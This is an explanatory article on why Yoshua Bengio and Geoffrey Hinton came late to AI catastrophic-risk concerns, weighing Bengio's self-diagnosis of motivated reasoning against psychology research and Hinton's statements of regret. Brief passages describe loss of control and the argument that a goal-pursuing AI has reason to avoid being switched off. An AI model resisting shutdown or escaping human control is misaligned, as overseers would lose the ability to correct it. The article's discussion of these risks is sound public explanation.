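# AI researchers who say bias kept them from taking catastrophic risk seriously

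## Who changed their minds, and what motivated reasoning means

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. Since 2023, Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI may cause a catastrophe. Bengio explained why his own worry came so late in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that he had gone on feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way", and that people who want to think well of themselves tend to brush troubling thoughts aside. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Bengio's self-diagnosis is unusual because it comes from a founder of the field. Hinton has voiced more limited regrets, and LeCun has not changed his mind.

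### The three laureates and the split of 2023

The Association for Computing Machinery gives the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) lists the winners as Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal; Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto; and LeCun, a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook. The three had known one another for decades. According to GeekWire, LeCun did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. All three had staked their careers on deep learning and succeeded. Silicon Republic's *'Nobel prize of computing' reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution* repeats the association's account that they were among a small group who kept to it through the "AI winter", when many of their peers doubted that it could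 work.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output falls from the right answer, and adjust every value slightly to shrink the error. They repeat this millions or billions of times. "Deep" means that the network has many layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. In 2003 Bengio showed that such a network could learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word, and today's chatbots build on that work. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows, which is one reason its builders cannot tell what it will do just by inspecting it.

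In the debate over AI, catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Bengio's essay mentions carelessness, malicious people and loss of control as possible causes. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not choose, and people cannot stop them. Many people think this sounds like science fiction, and researchers disagree sharply about it.

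Before 2022, few AI researchers felt any urgency about catastrophic risk. Bengio recalls that the common view, which he shared, was that human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". Existing systems were so much less competent than humans that they hardly seemed a threat. Those who held this view expected society to gain large benefits long before any danger arrived. They also thought little could be said about how to make future machines safe, since those machines would probably work quite differently from existing ones. This is Bengio's own recollection, written after he had given up the view, but he adds that many of his colleagues still held it in 2023.

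In November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Some weeks later, Hinton left Google to warn about the risks of AI. According to Bengio, the two had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". Both now expected AI to outperform people at every task within 5 to 20 years. Bengio, who gives that range with 90% confidence in his essay, had estimated decades or centuries only months earlier.

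LeCun saw the same systems and still publicly rejects the warnings. The three prizewinners have overlapping careers and access to the same published evidence, but they disagree about whether the work they were honored for endangers everyone. At least one of them has made a serious mistake. Bengio wrote his essay partly in response to this disagreement, and he argues that psychology may explain some of what the evidence does not.

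### Motivated reasoning

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. A person may want only to get the answer right, which tends to make them think harder and more carefully, or they may want one particular answer. "Motivated reasoning" usually refers to the second case, and here it means reasoning steered by what the reasoner wants to be true, usually without their being aware of it.

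Kunda's main claim is that wishes influence beliefs by affecting how people search for reasons. People cannot believe something just because they would like to. They try to be rational and look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In Kunda's example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university recalls more of her past successes than her failures, and she may work out a theory of why her temperament suits academic life. If the case holds together, she believes it and feels that she has weighed the matter fairly. She does not notice that her memory also contains material for the opposite case, which she would have found if she had wanted a different answer. If she cannot build a decent case, she has to accept the unwelcome answer.

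That limit means a motivated belief normally comes with respectable arguments, since the person would not hold it without them. Someone who can point to such arguments may therefore still be biased. Even then, the arguments may be good, because a wish can lead someone to a true conclusion as easily as to a false one.

It is hard to show that wanting something to be true affects whether people believe it. In the 1970s, critics objected that in every supposed case of motivated reasoning, people were just accepting what fit their earlier beliefs, which happened to be flattering. For example, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may have already thought smoking was fairly safe.

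Kunda designed a 1987 study to address this objection. Men and women read a scientific article reporting that caffeine caused serious health problems in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but consumption made no such difference among the men. Men who drink a lot of coffee presumably hold the same general beliefs about it as women who do, but they had nothing to fear from this article. *Motivated Thinking*, by Molden and Higgins, describes a follow-up in which the article reported only mild health problems, and a reader's caffeine consumption was no longer linked to how convincing she found it.

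In a later experiment, from 1998, the psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues pretended to test people for TAA, an enzyme that does not exist, and told all of them that the result was positive. They told half the participants that the enzyme was good for their health, and the other half that it was bad. They also said that the test's false-positive rate, the share of people without the enzyme whom it wrongly flags, was either 10% or 0.05%. Participants who got bad news largely dismissed the less reliable test, and judged the result only somewhat more valid when the test was nearly perfect. Those who got good news thought the result highly valid in both cases.

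Whether the test's false-positive rate is 10% or .05% should greatly affect how much people trust a positive result. Suppose that one person in twenty has the enzyme and that the test never misses it. Of 100 people, 5 have it and test positive. With a false-positive rate of 10%, another 9 or 10 of the remaining 95 also test positive, so a positive result is right only about a third of the time. At .05%, it is right about 99 times in 100. On these assumptions, the people with bad news were reasonable to doubt the poor test but much too slow to trust the good one, while the people with good news ignored a figure that should have changed their minds. This second error is easy to overlook, but motivated reasoning includes accepting welcome claims too easily as well as attacking unwelcome ones.

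Ditto had studied that asymmetry earlier with David Lopez. In their 1992 experiment, people put saliva on a strip of paper and watched whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and others that it meant good health. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, whose account is reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, those who hoped for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Molden and Higgins report that people become substantially less critical of unfavourable evidence when another task keeps their minds busy. This helps explain the delay, since finding fault takes effort and people make that effort when they dislike the conclusion.

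None of these experiments fully answers the old objection that people may be reasoning from what they already believe, not from what they want to be true. Someone who feels well has some reason to think a harmful enzyme less likely than a harmless one, so part of the doubt in the 1998 study may have been sound. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list this among three basic questions the field has not settled. Beliefs and wishes are hard to separate because they very often coincide and produce the same behaviour. The best recent attempts measure both. In a 2024 study, participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of that policy, some of them knowing its results and some not. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias. That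 seems the most likely general answer, but group results don't show how much of one person's error came from the wish, for example in the case of a researcher who in 2019 thought human-level AI was far off and was also glad to think so.

Hutmacher and colleagues report in their review that motivated reasoning tends to be strongest where a belief is central to a person's identity and the evidence is ambiguous. Both conditions hold for a scientist forecasting the consequences of his life's work. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it, since clinical psychologists making diagnoses also prefer information that supports what they already think. Findings on intelligence conflict. Some studies link better scientific reasoning to less bias, while in others able people use their ability to defend their existing views. There is also some evidence that people abandon a view they would have liked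 to keep once the evidence against it becomes strong enough.

### Lying, conflicts of interest and inattention

People who accuse a scientist of bias often mean one of several other things, and the differences matter for judging Bengio's account.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person believes what he says. A man who knows his car's gearbox is failing and tells a buyer that it runs perfectly is lying. If he plans to keep the car and has persuaded himself that the grinding noise comes from the cold weather, he is deceiving only himself, and he will set off on a long journey in it. Sincerity is therefore no defence against a charge of motivated reasoning, and someone could make that charge about Bengio's statements on AI before 2023 without doubting that he believed them.

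A person can have a financial conflict of interest without it affecting their judgment. A surveyor who gets most of her work from estate agents has one even when she reports every patch of damp. Money can lead to motivated reasoning, but so can other motives. A father may overrate his daughter's piano playing even though he has no financial stake in it. In Bengio's case, money looks like the weaker motive. TIME described him as an academic who, unlike most of his peers, was never tempted by industry's higher salaries, although GeekWire noted in 2019 that he advised Microsoft on AI. Hinton and LeCun both held senior posts at large technology companies.

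Inattention is the hardest to distinguish from motivated reasoning. A householder who has never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, has not reasoned about it at all. His neighbour, who read a leaflet about radon, felt uneasy and decided that old houses are draughty anyway, has reasoned, and her wish for the house to be safe probably influenced her conclusion. A man who sees the leaflet on the mat and somehow never picks it up falls between the two. Kunda mostly left studies of what people choose to look at out of her review, whereas Hutmacher and colleagues count the choice of information as one of the stages at which motivated reasoning can occur. Bengio's essay has elements of both inattention and motivated reasoning. He writes that for most of his career he did not think about the harmful uses of his research, which seemed purely academic, but that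 in later years he looked away.

His self-diagnosis raises two questions. Did he keep his old view because he wanted it to be true, or did he draw a fair conclusion from the evidence at the time, or never look into it? And if he was biased, what can we infer about other researchers, both those who still see no urgent danger and those who now warn of one?

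## Bengio's explanation of why he looked away from the risk

Bengio has explained his late change of mind many times since 2023, and his explanations vary. In the earliest, he mostly blames his failure to foresee how fast AI would develop. In October 2026, he wrote that he had believed what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing the work he loved. Whether his self-diagnosis is right depends partly on which explanation he is giving.

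### The interview with the BBC

Bengio opens his August 2023 essay by rejecting the BBC's May 31 headline, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. He writes that he never made such a statement to the BBC or anyone else, but the article quotes him as saying, "You could say I feel lost." Pringle (2023), *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, included the same quotation in Fortune that day.

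Only a recording could settle the conflict, but it may be smaller than it looks. Bengio denies the headline, which says he feels lost over his life's work. The quotation, "you could say I feel lost", does not mention his life's work, and someone who says it is only half-accepting a description, perhaps one the interviewer has just offered.

In any case, feeling lost in May 2023 would show that changing his mind was painful, but not why he did it so late. More usefully, the BBC also reported from the interview that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would evolve. That is regret over missing information rather than a confession of bias, like an engineer saying she would have built a bridge higher had she known about the flood.

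Bengio's own version of what he told the BBC suggests a different interpretation. He recalls saying that the situation is emotionally hard for people inside the field, especially for someone who has built a career and an identity on the idea of bringing something good to society. The BBC quoted the first half of that sentence and paraphrased the rest. In the essay, Bengio explains that he meant he was changing his mind about whether his work, which he describes as racing to close the gap between existing AI and human-level intelligence, fitted his values. That August, he gave TIME a harsher comparison, saying it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone.

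### From pure research to Russell's book

Bengio began his research career in 1986. He worked on the hypothesis that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence in both animals and machines. He describes those years as "a pure pursuit of knowledge, beautiful, but mostly detached from society". For most of that time he did not think about dual use, the potential for a tool to serve good or bad ends, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He now calls this wrong and short-sighted.

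About a decade before the essay, industry began to take over the field, and Bengio started thinking much more about AI's effects on society. By his own account, he concentrated on the good it could do. He applied AI to drug discovery and climate change, and worked on the biases that can lead an AI system to discriminate. He helped bring about the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and later led a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership of governments. He expected things to turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

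Bengio did care about harm, but he could work on all of these harms while continuing his main research, whereas taking loss of control seriously might have meant giving that research up. This pattern fits someone who was protecting his work without knowing it. It also fits someone who was attending to the harms with the best evidence behind them, since discrimination by AI systems was already happening and loss of control was not.

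Bengio had certainly heard of the larger danger. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's Parliament that he went to the university to study under Bengio because he already feared that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. He wanted to know what the experts thought and hoped they had good reasons not to worry, but he found that nobody was really thinking about it.

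Krueger describes this in his multi-part memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. He arrived in 2013 as a master's student. The next year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI might far surpass humans and then wipe them out, and the press picked up the idea. Bengio sent his research group's mailing list an article criticising an open letter on the subject from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He quoted a passage from the research agenda attached to the letter: a system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio saying that people worried because they "read too much science fiction", and arguing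 in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger credits Bengio with quickly softening from something like "this is nonsense" to the view that the concern was valid and a few people should probably think about it, but that other problems were more pressing. Bengio gives a similar account in his essay, where he writes that he thought it good that some people studied AI safety and was content to continue on his own course.

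Bengio remembers less of an argument than Krueger does. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him in the autumn of 2023 for *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio brought up Krueger unprompted and said that he "didn't really pay too much attention to this". But he had written eleven replies on the subject in one email thread, so simple inattention can't explain his view after about 2014. It might explain the years that followed, because a person who has judged a problem "valid but not pressing" can feel free to stop thinking about it. Bengio told Lovely that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable".

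In 2019 Bengio read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. Russell worries that AI systems may not behave as people intended, and that people may be unable to correct systems more capable than themselves. Bengio writes that he followed the argument intellectually but had not yet absorbed its emotional meaning for himself and his career. After reading the book, he still believed that AI research was on balance good for science and society.

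It is not obvious what the emotions were supposed to add, since an argument is no weaker for leaving its reader unmoved. But Bengio had agreed with Russell only that if people build superhuman machines without knowing how to control them, the result may be a disaster. No one can decide from that alone what to do this year without also estimating when such machines will be built. Bengio thought they were decades to centuries away, so he could agree with Russell without changing what he did.

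His other reassurances, that the benefits would come first and that nobody could yet design safeguards for unknown machines, also depended on the same forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Both are reasonable if it is a century away, but if it is ten years away, the benefits may not come first, and the machines that need safeguards are likely to resemble the ones already in the laboratory.

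Bengio told Lovely that Russell's book had shown him that making AI safe was not easy, so when his timeline shortened, "one plus one equals two". This suggests that in 2019 he was missing part of the argument, but in the essay he says that he lacked a feeling. The two accounts can both be true, but they suggest different remedies, and he has increasingly favored the second.

### ChatGPT and the new estimate

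Bengio had spent almost a decade trying to give deep learning systems the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists sometimes call "system 2", as distinct from quick intuition. He had argued in his papers that existing methods lacked some of the ingredients it needed. When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures. He found cases in which it gave incoherent answers, and took them as a sign that deliberate reasoning was still a long way off.

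This is the essay's plainest account of how Bengio handled a piece of evidence. The people in Peter Ditto's experiments also looked for faults in test results they disliked, but a scientist who has predicted where a system will fail should test it there first. Either wishful thinking or good method could therefore have led Bengio to look for ChatGPT's failures. It is more telling that he found some and still changed his mind. Within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed, because he saw that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and that ChatGPT could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning.

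GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress in its deliberate reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and simply used more computing power and trained for longer or on more and better data. If so, a larger scale could provide at least part of what he had thought would need a new idea. He had also spent over two years on a new training method of his own that might close the remaining gap. Either way, his estimate of decades to centuries no longer held, and he replaced it with 5 to 20 years. Lovely put the earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years, which Bengio confirmed.

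He also adopted an argument that Hinton had made in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, that human-level AI would become superhuman without any further discovery. Digital machines calculate exactly and can share what they have learned far faster than people can. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second, which amounts to less than half a megabyte in a full day of nonstop talking. Many computers could therefore study different material at once, pool the results, and learn faster than any person or group of people.

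Bengio next considered misuse. He realised that language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and that anyone with a little data and almost no money could retrain a harmless-looking model for a malicious purpose. AutoGPT, a program that made a chatbot pursue goals on the internet, showed how easily a system that answers questions could become one that acts. By his account, he started reading more about AI safety only after this, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had read some of that literature years before, but did not go back to it until his forecast changed.

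### The causes he names

In the essay Bengio runs several causes together, and not all of them are biases.

Bengio dwells most on self-image. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and he adds that this belief gives them the energy to do the work. It hurts to think that one may have contributed to something hugely destructive. His remark to the BBC about career and identity concerns how much a person stands to lose. A first-year student who wants just as much to be a good person can easily change subjects, while Bengio had spent 37 years in his by 2023.

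Bengio also took comfort in reassuring arguments. These are more the means by which a motive works than a motive in themselves. In Kunda's theory, people need respectable reasons to believe what they want to believe, and Bengio had several, none of them stupid.

Bengio held these views partly because his colleagues did. Trusting one's colleagues is usually sensible, and someone with no preference about the answer might have done the same. But their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Bengio told Lovely he guessed that only about one in a thousand machine learning researchers used to pay attention to the question. If that is even roughly right, most of those who agreed with him had not looked into it either. Some who had doubts may also have kept quiet. Krueger testified that for most of his time in the field, the risk of extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for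 their careers if they raised it.

Krueger also suspected a motive. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that deep learning had long been the underdog, and that its leaders did not want to hear that its success might be a bad thing just as it was starting to succeed. He knew Bengio at the time, which makes his account useful. But he wrote it long after Bengio had begun to criticise himself in public, so it does not independently confirm Bengio's explanation.

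In 2023, Bengio gave the problem a technical name, "confirmation or self-serving biases", without choosing between the two. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and accept whatever fits what one already believes, even when nobody cares about the belief. Only self-serving bias, which favours conclusions that flatter or benefit the person who draws them, is motivated reasoning.

He also does not apply either term specifically to his earlier self. He offers them as a caution to both sides of the debate in 2023, himself included. The passage about self-image is similarly limited. It explains why the danger was hard to accept once he had begun to see it, but it is written about "us" and "human nature", and he does not explicitly say that he held his old view in 2019 because he wanted it to be true. He says that in 2019 he felt good about his work while "somehow looking the other way".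 Readers will naturally connect the two passages, and Bengio probably meant them to, but he did not state the connection until later.

### How the diagnosis hardened

By January 2026, Bengio had named the bias in an interview mainly about his renewed optimism, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He discussed how people at AI companies come to see their own work as beneficial. "Psychologists call it motivated cognition," he said, using a near-synonym for motivated reasoning. He added that people do not even allow certain thoughts to arise if those thoughts threaten who they think they are. He said he had experienced his own research this way, until the question of whether his children would have a future "kind of exploded in my face".

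This does not quite describe his own case, because he had already encountered the thought that AI might escape human control. Krueger had put it to him in writing, and he had answered. He may instead have avoided the further thought that his own work was part of the problem. That would fit his remark that he understood Russell's argument without taking in what it meant for him and his career.

Rob Wiblin (2026) recorded an interview with Bengio on April 16, 2026, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin asked about his dismissive public remarks in 2019. Bengio said he made them mainly because he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future, and that society could reap the benefits of AI well before then. He said he had been exposed to the idea of loss of control for more than a decade, had read some of the safety literature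 and Russell's book, and had had Krueger as a student. But he was working on making AI smarter, he said, and "you want to feel good about your work. That's it. It's not money." Wiblin asked whether he really thought that was the reason, and Bengio said yes.

In the 2023 essay, Bengio wrote of the same arguments, "At that time, I believed the arguments". There he presents his belief as a reason for not worrying that turned out to be mistaken, whereas in 2026 he presents it as a way to avoid facing the risk. The two accounts are compatible, since motivated reasoners sincerely believe their arguments, and Bengio told Wiblin that the drive to look the other way was unconscious. But only the later account includes the claim that he would have thought differently if he had wanted something else.

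Bengio agreed with Wiblin that many people with no financial stake in AI also see no serious problem, and he ruled out money as his own motive. The motive he describes, wanting to feel good about his work, is one a salaried academic can have as easily as a shareholder. Other rewards may also have played a part, since prizes, students and the respect of peers depend on the work being worth doing, though he may be including these in feeling good about it.

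He gives this explanation most strongly in an open letter of October 8, 2026, which the news site Transformer published as *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*. The letter is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", and that he minimised the arguments of colleagues who warned that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face that his life's work might do harm. He also writes, as he had not in the 2023 essay, that he used to tell himself that if the catastrophic risks were real, other people would necessarily find the fixes in time.

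Bengio also gives a new motive when he writes that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. Loving one's work and wanting to feel virtuous about it usually go together, but the two motives would conflict in a researcher offered a worthier project that bored him. If love of the work was the stronger motive, Bengio's good works of 2017 to 2022 could have reassured him about his character without making him any readier to question his research.

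Between 2023 and 2026 Bengio's wording went from looking the other way, to hiding, to falling into a trap, but the firmer wording is not additional evidence that his diagnosis is correct. He does not report having learned anything new about his state of mind in 2019, and he cites the same facts as in 2023, which are Krueger, Russell's book and the distant forecast. His purpose has also changed, because in the letter he asks other researchers to give up their jobs and uses his own story as part of the appeal. He may still be getting closer to the truth about himself, since distance can help and someone who has already admitted a large mistake in public has less left to protect.

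### One emotion against another

If a wish kept Bengio from acting on arguments he understood, better arguments might not have helped. He told 80,000 Hours that when an emotion makes people do the wrong thing, most can't overcome it by reason alone and need a second emotion to counter it, an idea he attributes to Buddhists. For him, the first emotion was the wish to feel good about his work, and the second was love of his children. After ChatGPT, he could no longer hide from himself the possibility that AI was heading for something terrible, and he could not have lived with himself if he had carried on as before.

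In the 2023 essay, Bengio writes about his grandson, who was then 20 months old. On the new estimate of 5 to 20 years, the boy would be between six and twenty-one when human-level AI arrived.

Bengio's love for his family cannot alone explain when he became alarmed. He already had children in 2019, when he read Russell and was not moved to act. His grandson was born later, but almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, and Bengio reports no alarm during that year. The new forecast is the obvious candidate for the missing cause. Yet the old forecast of 20 to 100 years, taken literally, was not very comforting either, because most of that range lies within the lifetime of a child born in 2021. Bengio could have worked this out at any time, and it seems that he did not, or that it did not trouble him. This is perhaps the best support in his story for the claim that he was hiding behind the date,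 because "decades away" is reassuring only to someone who does not ask who will still be alive then.

Bengio says his love for his children made him willing to find out whether the danger was real, though that love was not evidence about AI. He told 80,000 Hours that for a while he was worried but still hoped somebody would have an answer that would reassure him, so he talked to people who thought everything would be fine. Those conversations taught him the arguments on both sides but did not reassure him. This is close to what Kunda's theory predicts for someone who wants a conclusion and cannot build a decent case for it.

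In the essay, Bengio calls it horrible even to entertain thoughts of catastrophe, and admits that on some days he still wishes he could brush them away and be as he was before 2023. He told Wiblin that deciding to do something about the problem relieved his anxiety, even though success wasn't guaranteed. Many researchers who see no urgent danger also love their children, and Bengio says he doesn't know why that love leads some people to face the risk and not others.

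## What Hinton regrets and what he does not

Geoffrey Hinton has said that he wishes he had worried about AI sooner, and that people might have been better off without it. He has also said at least three times that he would do the same research again. Journalists often report these statements as regret for his life's work, which makes him sound closer to Bengio than he is. Bengio says he believed something because he wanted to, while Hinton mostly says he did not know and expected the danger to come much later.

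### His statements from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Hinton worked for Google, which had bought his three-person company two years earlier, and he gave the keynote speech at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. In *The Doomsday Invention*, the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) reports finding him there in conversation with Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before. Hinton said that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in the camp that is hopeless. Bostrom asked if he meant that it would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorize people, and that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that the truth was that "the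 prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Khatchadourian heard an echo of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after it works. In 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase that line whenever people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. The newspaper added that he no longer did.

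That interview appeared on May 1, 2023, as Hinton left Google. According to DW, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and he denied that he wanted to criticise the company. He was explaining what he had felt free to say, and did not suggest that working for Google had affected what he believed. In the same interview, he made his best-known remark on responsibility, saying that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he had not. Prakash (2023) repeats the remark in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, under the headline claim that Hinton regretted his life's work.

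In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile published in November 2023, Joshua Rothman asked Geoffrey Hinton why people shouldn't simply unplug AI. Hinton answered that it was not unreasonable to say we would be better off without it, just as we might have been better off without fossil fuels. But he thought people would not give it up, because nations compete and AI is so useful. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio programme about the profile, Hinton called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks", and Rothman said Hinton did not regret what he had done.

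Hinton clarified the regret that the New York Times had reported when a journalist asked him about it in October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Scienceline's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to two AI innovators* (2024), he distinguished between guilt over something you knew you should not have done and regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may not turn out well. He said his regret was about how things may turn out.

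That December he was in Stockholm to collect the prize. He told a press conference that he would do the same again, but that superintelligence was coming faster than he had thought. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as adding, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." The day before, an interviewer had asked him what he could have done differently in his career, and the Nobel Prize published the exchange as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton said he would like to have been concerned about the existential threat sooner. He said he had always thought that superintelligence was a long way off, that worrying about it could wait, and that the job for the time being was to make machines more intelligent.

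A year later he gave his fullest account of what he regrets to Jany Zhao, the publisher of Barron's China. Sun (2025) reports in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* that he again denied any guilty regret. He said that when he was helping to develop AI, he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks", and that he would do the same again with the same knowledge. He did regret "a bit" that AI was arriving faster than expected, because there might not be enough time to work out how to coexist with it.

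Hinton's tone has since become gloomier. In January 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that it made him "very sad" that he had put his life into developing something that was now extremely dangerous, and that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. NDTV's *Makes Me Very Sad* reported this as regret at having created AI. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that we might have been better off never developing AI, and TechRadar used the remark as a headline, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*.

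Hinton allowed in 2023, speaking to Rothman, that the view was reasonable, and in November 2026 he went only slightly further by allowing that it might be true. Both remarks are about AI, not his own conduct. Someone who believes that AI would have arrived without him can think it has made the world worse and still have no reason to regret his choice of career.

### Guilty regret and other kinds

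Guilty regret, in Hinton's sense, is regret for an act that you knew was wrong when you did it. A builder might feel it if he used too little cement to save money and the wall fell on someone. A person can also regret an outcome without having done anything wrong. A doctor might prescribe a drug that every trial has found safe, and years later researchers might discover that it damages the heart. She may deeply regret the harm, yet she would prescribe the drug again knowing only what she knew then. Hinton says his regret is of this second kind.

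But many people who do harm are in neither position. Suppose a colleague had written to the doctor about heart trouble in several patients, and she had put the letter in a drawer because she had recommended the drug to everyone she knew and didn't want to hear anything against it. She didn't know she was doing wrong, so she can't feel guilty regret as Hinton defines it. She also can't honestly blame the harm entirely on bad luck. Bengio's account of himself resembles this case. Someone who admits bias is saying that he would have seen the problem, or at least looked for it, if he hadn't preferred to believe it wasn't there. He can't defend himself by saying he would do the same again with the same knowledge, because the fault lies in how he handled that knowledge, or in why he didn't have more of it.

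Hinton's distinction leaves out this case, although one of his own regrets is close to it. When he told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he wished he had thought sooner about what was going to happen, he was regretting a failure to think about something he could have thought about, rather than an outcome. He mentioned that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than they were. This mild self-criticism fits awkwardly with his claim that he would do the same again, since with the same knowledge and habits he would presumably neglect safety again. He probably means that he would do the same research but wishes he had also thought about safety at the time.

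Hinton's explanation, that most people don't think about this problem until it gets close, describes ordinary inattention rather than bias. He had devoted as much of his life to neural networks as Bengio had, so wishful thinking may well have influenced him too. But he has not said so in any of these statements, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the word "regret" alone that he, like Bengio, was reporting motivated reasoning.

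### How much he knew in 2015

Hinton says he was not very aware of the risks. How believable this is depends on the period he means, but it is easy to believe about the early decades. He told Rothman that his neural networks then couldn't do anything better than a child could. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, it didn't bother him that the AI that destroys the world is a neural network, and he was pleased that the film portrayed the technology as promising. He thought he was contributing to a project that might succeed in a century, after his death.

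By 2015, Hinton's defense no longer holds for misuse. Asked whether AI would be a cause for good, he told Bostrom that he expected governments to use it to terrorize people. That expectation is difficult to reconcile with having thought that AI would be "mainly good", and he stayed at Google for almost eight more years after stating it. His forecast of 2070 for human-level AI doesn't help him here, because governments don't need AI that advanced to spy on people or frighten them, and by his own account they had already begun to try.

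Hinton's remarks deserve some weight even if they were small talk at the end of a conference, because he gave a specific reason for his pessimism and a specific example. He also used the Oppenheimer line often, so his answer about the sweetness of discovery was not a slip. The phrase "the camp that is hopeless" does have something of the manner of the snarky one-sentence e-mail replies that Rothman says Hinton enjoys sending.

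The case is more mixed for loss of control. After the exchange with Bostrom, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology makes this possible, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Nine years later, in his Nobel interview, he used the same example as a reason for urgent research. He therefore already had the argument in 2015, and has since changed his mind mainly about the timing.

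His date was late even by the standards of the time. Bostrom had recently polled AI researchers, and the median answer gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050. Hinton's earliest possible date was 2070. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, according to Prakash. Two months later 9to5Google quoted him as having thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". These answers concern slightly different milestones, but all put the danger decades away. In 2023 he cut the estimate to 20 years or less. By December 2024 he thought there was an even chance of AI smarter than people in 4 to 19 years.

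Someone who expects a danger in 55 years can reasonably leave it to people who will be closer to it and will know what the machines are like. This is a fair excuse for not working on the problem of control in 2015 if people can find a solution in the time available, but Hinton doubted that they could. On the day of their exchange, Bostrom had complained to an audience member that people tend to think controlling AI will be either hopeless or easy, and that both views imply nobody needs to make an effort now. Hinton's remark about the hopeless camp seems to refer to that complaint. If he meant it, he was as free to carry on with his research as Bengio was, though his reason was pessimism and Bengio's was optimism.

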